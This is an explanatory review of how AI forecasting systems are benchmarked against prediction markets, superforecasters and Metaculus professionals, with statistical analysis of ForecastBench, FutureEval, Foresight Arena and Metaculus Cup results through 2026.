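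Real orders may not fill at the quoted price. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy* (2026), which simulates bets on economic statistics, gives the total trading in some of these markets. The market on American economic growth in the last quarter of 2025 had $455,385 in trades, but the one on inflation in January 2026 had only $69,472, spread over several possible ranges and the whole life of the market. With so little trading, a large order uses up the cheapest contracts. If 200 contracts are on sale at 50 cents and the rest cost 60 cents, a $1,000 order buys 1,700 contracts, not the 2,000 that a simulation at the quoted price assumes. If each contract has a 60% chance of paying $1, the expected profit is $20 instead of $200.

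*PredictionMarketBench* (2026) makes simulated trading more realistic by replaying recorded buy and sell orders and charging the exchange's fees. An active language-model agent made large losses, while a simple rule that trades on unusual price movements was profitable in volatile periods. These results are weak evidence about language models in general because the benchmark has only four episodes, all from January 2026. PolyBench (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) covers both forecasting and trading, using live data from prediction markets.

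### Measuring an edge over the market without trading

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) also compares agents with the market, but without bets, so bet sizes cannot affect the score. Its Alpha Score is the market's Brier score minus the agent's on the same questions. If the market probability is 60%, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the Alpha Score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that copies the market scores zero. Like the Brier score, the Alpha Score is strictly proper, because the market's part of the formula does not depend on the agent's forecast.

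Foresight Arena also records forecasts on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that nobody can secretly edit. An agent first publishes a code calculated from its forecasts and a secret number. The code does not reveal the forecasts, so other agents can't copy them. After the deadline, the agent publishes the forecasts and the secret number, and a program on the blockchain checks that they produce the same code.

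This prevents an organizer from changing an agent's forecasts afterwards or hiding its bad results. Because anyone can register, it offers less protection against a developer who enters many agents and advertises only the best one. The paper's abstract describes its results as simulated, with live results to follow, although the introduction refers to a live evaluation. So far, the paper offers a method but no evidence about how well any model forecasts.

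Its most useful result is an estimate that an organizer needs about 350 resolved predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting an agent with a true Alpha Score of 0.02. That is a very large edge. Even an agent that knew every true probability would reach it only if the market's prices were typically wrong by about 14 percentage points, since 0.14² is about 0.02.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an edge half as large takes about four times as many predictions. By the same rule, detecting GPT-5's 0.003 lead over the market in Prophet Arena would take more than 15,000 predictions. The number would be lower for a model that stays close to the market price, because its Alpha Score varies less between questions, and higher if many questions depended on the same few events.

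## Do AI systems now forecast as well as the best people?

Two live benchmarks, ForecastBench and FutureEval, compare AI systems with people who have outstanding forecasting records. In 2025, the human forecasters were ahead on both. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were so close to them that chance could explain the difference. People who follow the field disagree about whether this means AI has caught up.

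### ForecastBench from October 2025 to autumn 2026

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters led the tournament leaderboard with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. Leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The researchers extended that trend and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of December 2025 to January 2028.

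Outside developers could now enter their own systems. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (January 2026), Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported that two of these entries shared second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. One was a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, which forecast each question eight times using web search and averaged the results. The other, from the company Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning. The researchers still expected AI systems to match superforecasters overall in November, on dataset questions in June and on market questions in August.

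AI systems reached both milestones slightly early. The Forecasting Research Institute says they matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Dominus says they first led on market questions on 29 June. On 16 July, the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system ranked highest, and the others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

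The scores were still close in the autumn. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports Brier Index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. The gap between the top two is about 0.001 on the Brier scale. The 68.9 is the score of the median forecast from a group of about eight, although Harford attributes it to "the typical superforecaster". A group's median forecast usually beats most of its members, so a system that matches it is probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone.

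### What a p-value of 0.41 shows

The institute tested each system against the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

As with Schoenegger and colleagues' crowd of twelve models, failing to find a difference between two forecasters does not show that they are equally good, because the test may have had too few questions to detect one. To show that they are equally good, a test has to rule out every gap large enough to matter, and the July announcement does not include an upper limit on the gap.

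Dominus's figures allow a rough calculation for market questions. Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.0220, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0055 to 0.0403. The superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, with an interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi is therefore ahead by 0.0047. The intervals imply standard errors of about 0.0089 and 0.0086, and because the two forecasters answered different questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly

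√(0.0089² + 0.0086²) ≈ 0.0124.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.029 in Cassi's favor to 0.020 against it, so humans could still be ahead on market questions by as much as they were overall in October 2025.

Testing Cassi on more questions would narrow this range only a little, because much of the uncertainty comes from the human score. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and only 57 of them had resolved by August 2026. The institute reasonably describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

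### Six seasons against professionals

In FutureEval, Metaculus's professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots, so their scores can be compared without adjusting for difficulty. The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
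| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The first five rows come from Metaculus' analysis of the spring season. The summer score comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, released on 1 December. The summer score's interval in the table was calculated from the published p-value.

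The spring bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on the 227 questions the professionals did not answer. Metaculus took the median of the bots' forecasts on yes-or-no questions and averaged their probability distributions on numerical questions. It combined the ten professionals' forecasts in the same way.

The significance test compares the average score with its standard error:

t = average score / (s / √n),

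where s is the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions and n is the number of questions. In spring 2026, the average over 99 questions was −1.25 and the standard error was about 1.8, so t was about −0.7. Metaculus reports a p-value of 0.247 from a one-sided test, which asks only whether the professionals were better. A two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would give about 0.49. In the second quarter of 2025, t was about −4.6, far too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

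The summer result is no stronger as evidence of equality than the spring result, even though its two-sided p-value was 0.935. The summer score was closer to zero, but the score and p-value together imply a standard error of about 3.2, nearly twice as large as in spring. The summer data are compatible with the bots giving the true outcome anywhere from 6% less to 6% more probability than the professionals did, on a geometric average.

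The improvement since 2025 is much clearer. The bot team's score rose by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, about four times the standard error of that change. The bots also had fewer large misses, and the standard deviation of their scores on individual questions fell from about 42 to 18. Their earlier scores show no obvious trend, and Metaculus notes that the bots' true score could have been −15 in all four of the early seasons.

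The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions. If both teams were equally likely to win each question, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But this doesn't show that the professionals were more accurate overall, because they could have won many questions by small margins and lost a few by large ones.

Single bots have not done as well as the team. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four. Against the professional team, the best spring bot scored −4.5 on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots lowered a team's score, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1.

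The answer format may also have helped the bots. In spring, they were ahead on numerical questions (+3.5) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.5), though Metaculus warns that the samples for each question type are small. Bots submit numerical forecasts through software, and some put all their probability on whole numbers when the answer has to be a whole number. People can't do this because they draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

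### Places in the Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, and bots and people answer the same 50 or 60 questions each season. The table shows the leading bot's rank and the best result Metaculus reports for one of its own simple bots.

| Cup | Leading bot | Metaculus's own bot |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Mantic, 8th | 37th of 551 |
| Autumn 2025 | Mantic, 4th | 23rd of 539 |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen, 3rd | 33rd of 1,130 |

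*Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2025) quotes a press report that Mantic's eighth place was the first time a bot had reached the top ten. People took the first two places in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places and one called laertes was first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but cautions that these are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

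The Cup ranks entrants by total points, so a place in the top few percent is less impressive for a bot, which answers nearly every question, than it sounds. People who answer only a few questions have almost no chance of ranking high. Metaculus's bot finished in the top 3% of the spring field, but *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of its own research, also compares it with the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions. The bot ranked 33rd both overall and within this group, which puts it in the group's lower half.

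Rankings also change a lot between seasons. In July, Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compared the spring winners with the summer standings so far. Two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, while the bot Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th. Alexander concluded that the best people and the best bots were too close to tell apart. In November, Alexander wrote more confidently that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. The results support "equal" reasonably well, but the claim that AI forecasters "beat" top humans depends on individual rankings, where luck plays a large part.

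### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied to the July announcement eight days later with *Not So Fast*. The company objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, in July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time", and lists this first among its caveats.

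An old baseline does not necessarily favour AI. If the difficulty adjustment works, the superforecasters' score still measures how well they forecast in 2024. Errors in the adjustment could help either side. The old baseline is more likely to favour AI if people have improved since then, and they may have, because they can use AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo improved their accuracy by 24 to 28%. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis.

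Good Judgment also argues that the study did not let superforecasters work as they normally do. The company usually assigns at least 16 people to a question, lets them update their forecasts, and organizes them in teams, which did better than individuals in a randomized trial. ForecastBench had about eight people per question and little updating. But Good Judgment overstates the difference when it describes them as "working largely alone", since they saw each other's forecasts and discussed them in the later part of the study. On FutureEval, the bot team matched the professionals even though the professionals can also read one another's forecasts and comments, and have three days for each question.

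Good Judgment's best argument in April was the human lead on market questions, where superforecasters scored 80.3 and the nearest AI system scored 75.8 (Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059). By August, Cassi's system was ahead, with 76.6 to the superforecasters' 75.6. The institute emphasizes this result because it considers market questions the better test of human-like skill.

Good Judgment again objects that some market questions are really dataset questions, this time citing two of the institute's own examples: whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The July question is a good example, since temperature records and weather models provide most of the evidence. The Messi question is less convincing because, although a sports database can settle the answer, a forecaster still has to judge the players' fitness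 and how far their teams will get. Neither organization reports separate scores for market questions with and without a long data series behind them, which would be the useful comparison.

The company also cited Metaculus's statement that professionals had led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarter. That was true of the results published by July, but those results only covered the period up to mid-2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results on 2 September.

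AI systems that forecast as well as the best people can still make the same mistakes as them. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Alexander gives this as one example of forecasters repeatedly underestimating AI progress.

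### Do the leading systems copy the market?

GPT-4.5 did little more than repeat the market prices that ForecastBench supplied. Good Judgment says nobody has checked whether the current leading systems do the same.

Cassi's system uses the market price. When its own forecast differs a lot from the price, a language model reviews the disagreement and can change the forecast. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. Some anonymous entries stay even closer to the market. Dominus found that an entry called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. This doesn't prove that red-lizard copied the price, because about half of the questions have prices close to 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would give a similar answer. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

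Copying a question's market price cannot by itself explain the top scores. In August, an entrant that submitted the supplied prices unchanged would have scored 70.9 on market questions, and one that looked up the price on the due date would have scored 72.3. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6, both well above these results. A system could still gain an advantage with little judgment of its own by finding a more accurate market on the same event.

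The edge over the crowd, which Foresight Arena calls the Alpha Score, gives no credit for copying. If an event has a true probability of q, the market price is m, and the forecaster reports p, the expected edge in Brier score is

(m − q)² − (p − q)².

Suppose the price is 50% and the true probability is 60%. A forecaster who predicts 55% has an expected edge of 0.0075, and one who predicts 45% has an expected edge of −0.0125. The average edge therefore shows whether a forecaster's disagreements with the crowd contain useful information.

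Dominus calculated the edge for 527 entrants, including the superforecasters. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. An entrant that alone beat the market would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass this correction, but Dominus's method could not produce one below 0.0005, so it could not have confirmed such an entrant, however good. Cassi's p-value was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017.

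Dominus argues that these two can be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for leading on mostly the same questions. About 90 entrants were close enough to the market that they may have had no true edge or deficit. If none of them had an edge and their results were independent, there would still be a 30% chance of at least one reaching a p-value of 0.004.

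Cassi's edge of 0.022 is also large enough to suggest some luck. Even a perfect forecaster could gain that much on average only if prices were typically wrong by about 15 percentage points. If the prices near 0% and 100% were accurate, the others would have to be wrong by about 21 points. The superforecasters' edge of 0.017 suggests some luck for the same reason.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examined 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that leading models added almost no information to market prices, even as the models grew. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, although only one round of their forecasts was available. The result concerns the models themselves and may not apply to systems like Cassi's.

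The Financial Times tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market, and its explanations cited market-based trackers. Superforecasters beat the market, for example by staying at 100% for a rate cut in September 2025 while the market was in the low 90s. An overconfident forecaster would also have done well on that question. The Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the sample is small.

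### How a lucky forecaster can lead

An overconfident forecaster can win when one event decides many questions, as the hidden coin does in Paleka and colleagues' example. Suppose ten of a tournament's 50 questions will resolve Yes if a ceasefire holds and No if it collapses, and the chance that it holds is 50%. A calibrated bot answers 50% to all ten, and an overconfident one answers 90%. They give the same answers to the other 40 questions.

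| | Honest bot, ten questions | Reckless bot, ten questions | Reckless bot's overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire holds | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.048 better |
| Ceasefire collapses | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.112 worse |

The reckless bot does 0.032 worse on average, but it finishes ahead half of the time. If the ten questions were independent, it would finish ahead only if at least eight of them resolved Yes, which has a 5.5% chance. When it wins, its margin is more than twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

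A system is more likely to top a ranking by luck when there are many entrants, because whichever way a big event turns out, one of them will probably have predicted it. A developer can also enter several versions of the same system and publicize the best. Three entries from one company, Torchcast, led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July. Metaculus reduces the problem in its bot rankings by giving related questions less weight, but it does not do this for the questions it shares with the professionals.

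Related questions also make confidence intervals too narrow. If the scores on n questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions and a correlation of only 0.05, that is 57/3.8, or 15 questions, and the true confidence interval would be almost twice as wide as the calculated one. Nobody has published the actual correlation. But all the human forecasts date from July 2024, so a single event, such as that November's American election, could have affected many of them. The AI entrants' forecasts come from up to 33 rounds, which spreads their risk over many more events.

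Reports of trading profits are also hard to interpret. One founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. Alexander suggests that a bot could also profit without forecasting better than people, by checking hundreds of markets a week and betting on mispriced ones before people get to them.

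Harford reported that the Forecasting Research Institute was collecting more human forecasts, but no results from the superforecaster round planned for autumn 2026 seem to have appeared by early December. A direct comparison will also need enough questions. In the 2024 round, the superforecasters' edge over the market had a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question. If the difference between superforecasters and an AI system varies as much, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.01 requires about

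(2.8 × 0.065 / 0.01)² ≈ 330

independent questions, compared with the 200 that superforecasters answered in 2024.
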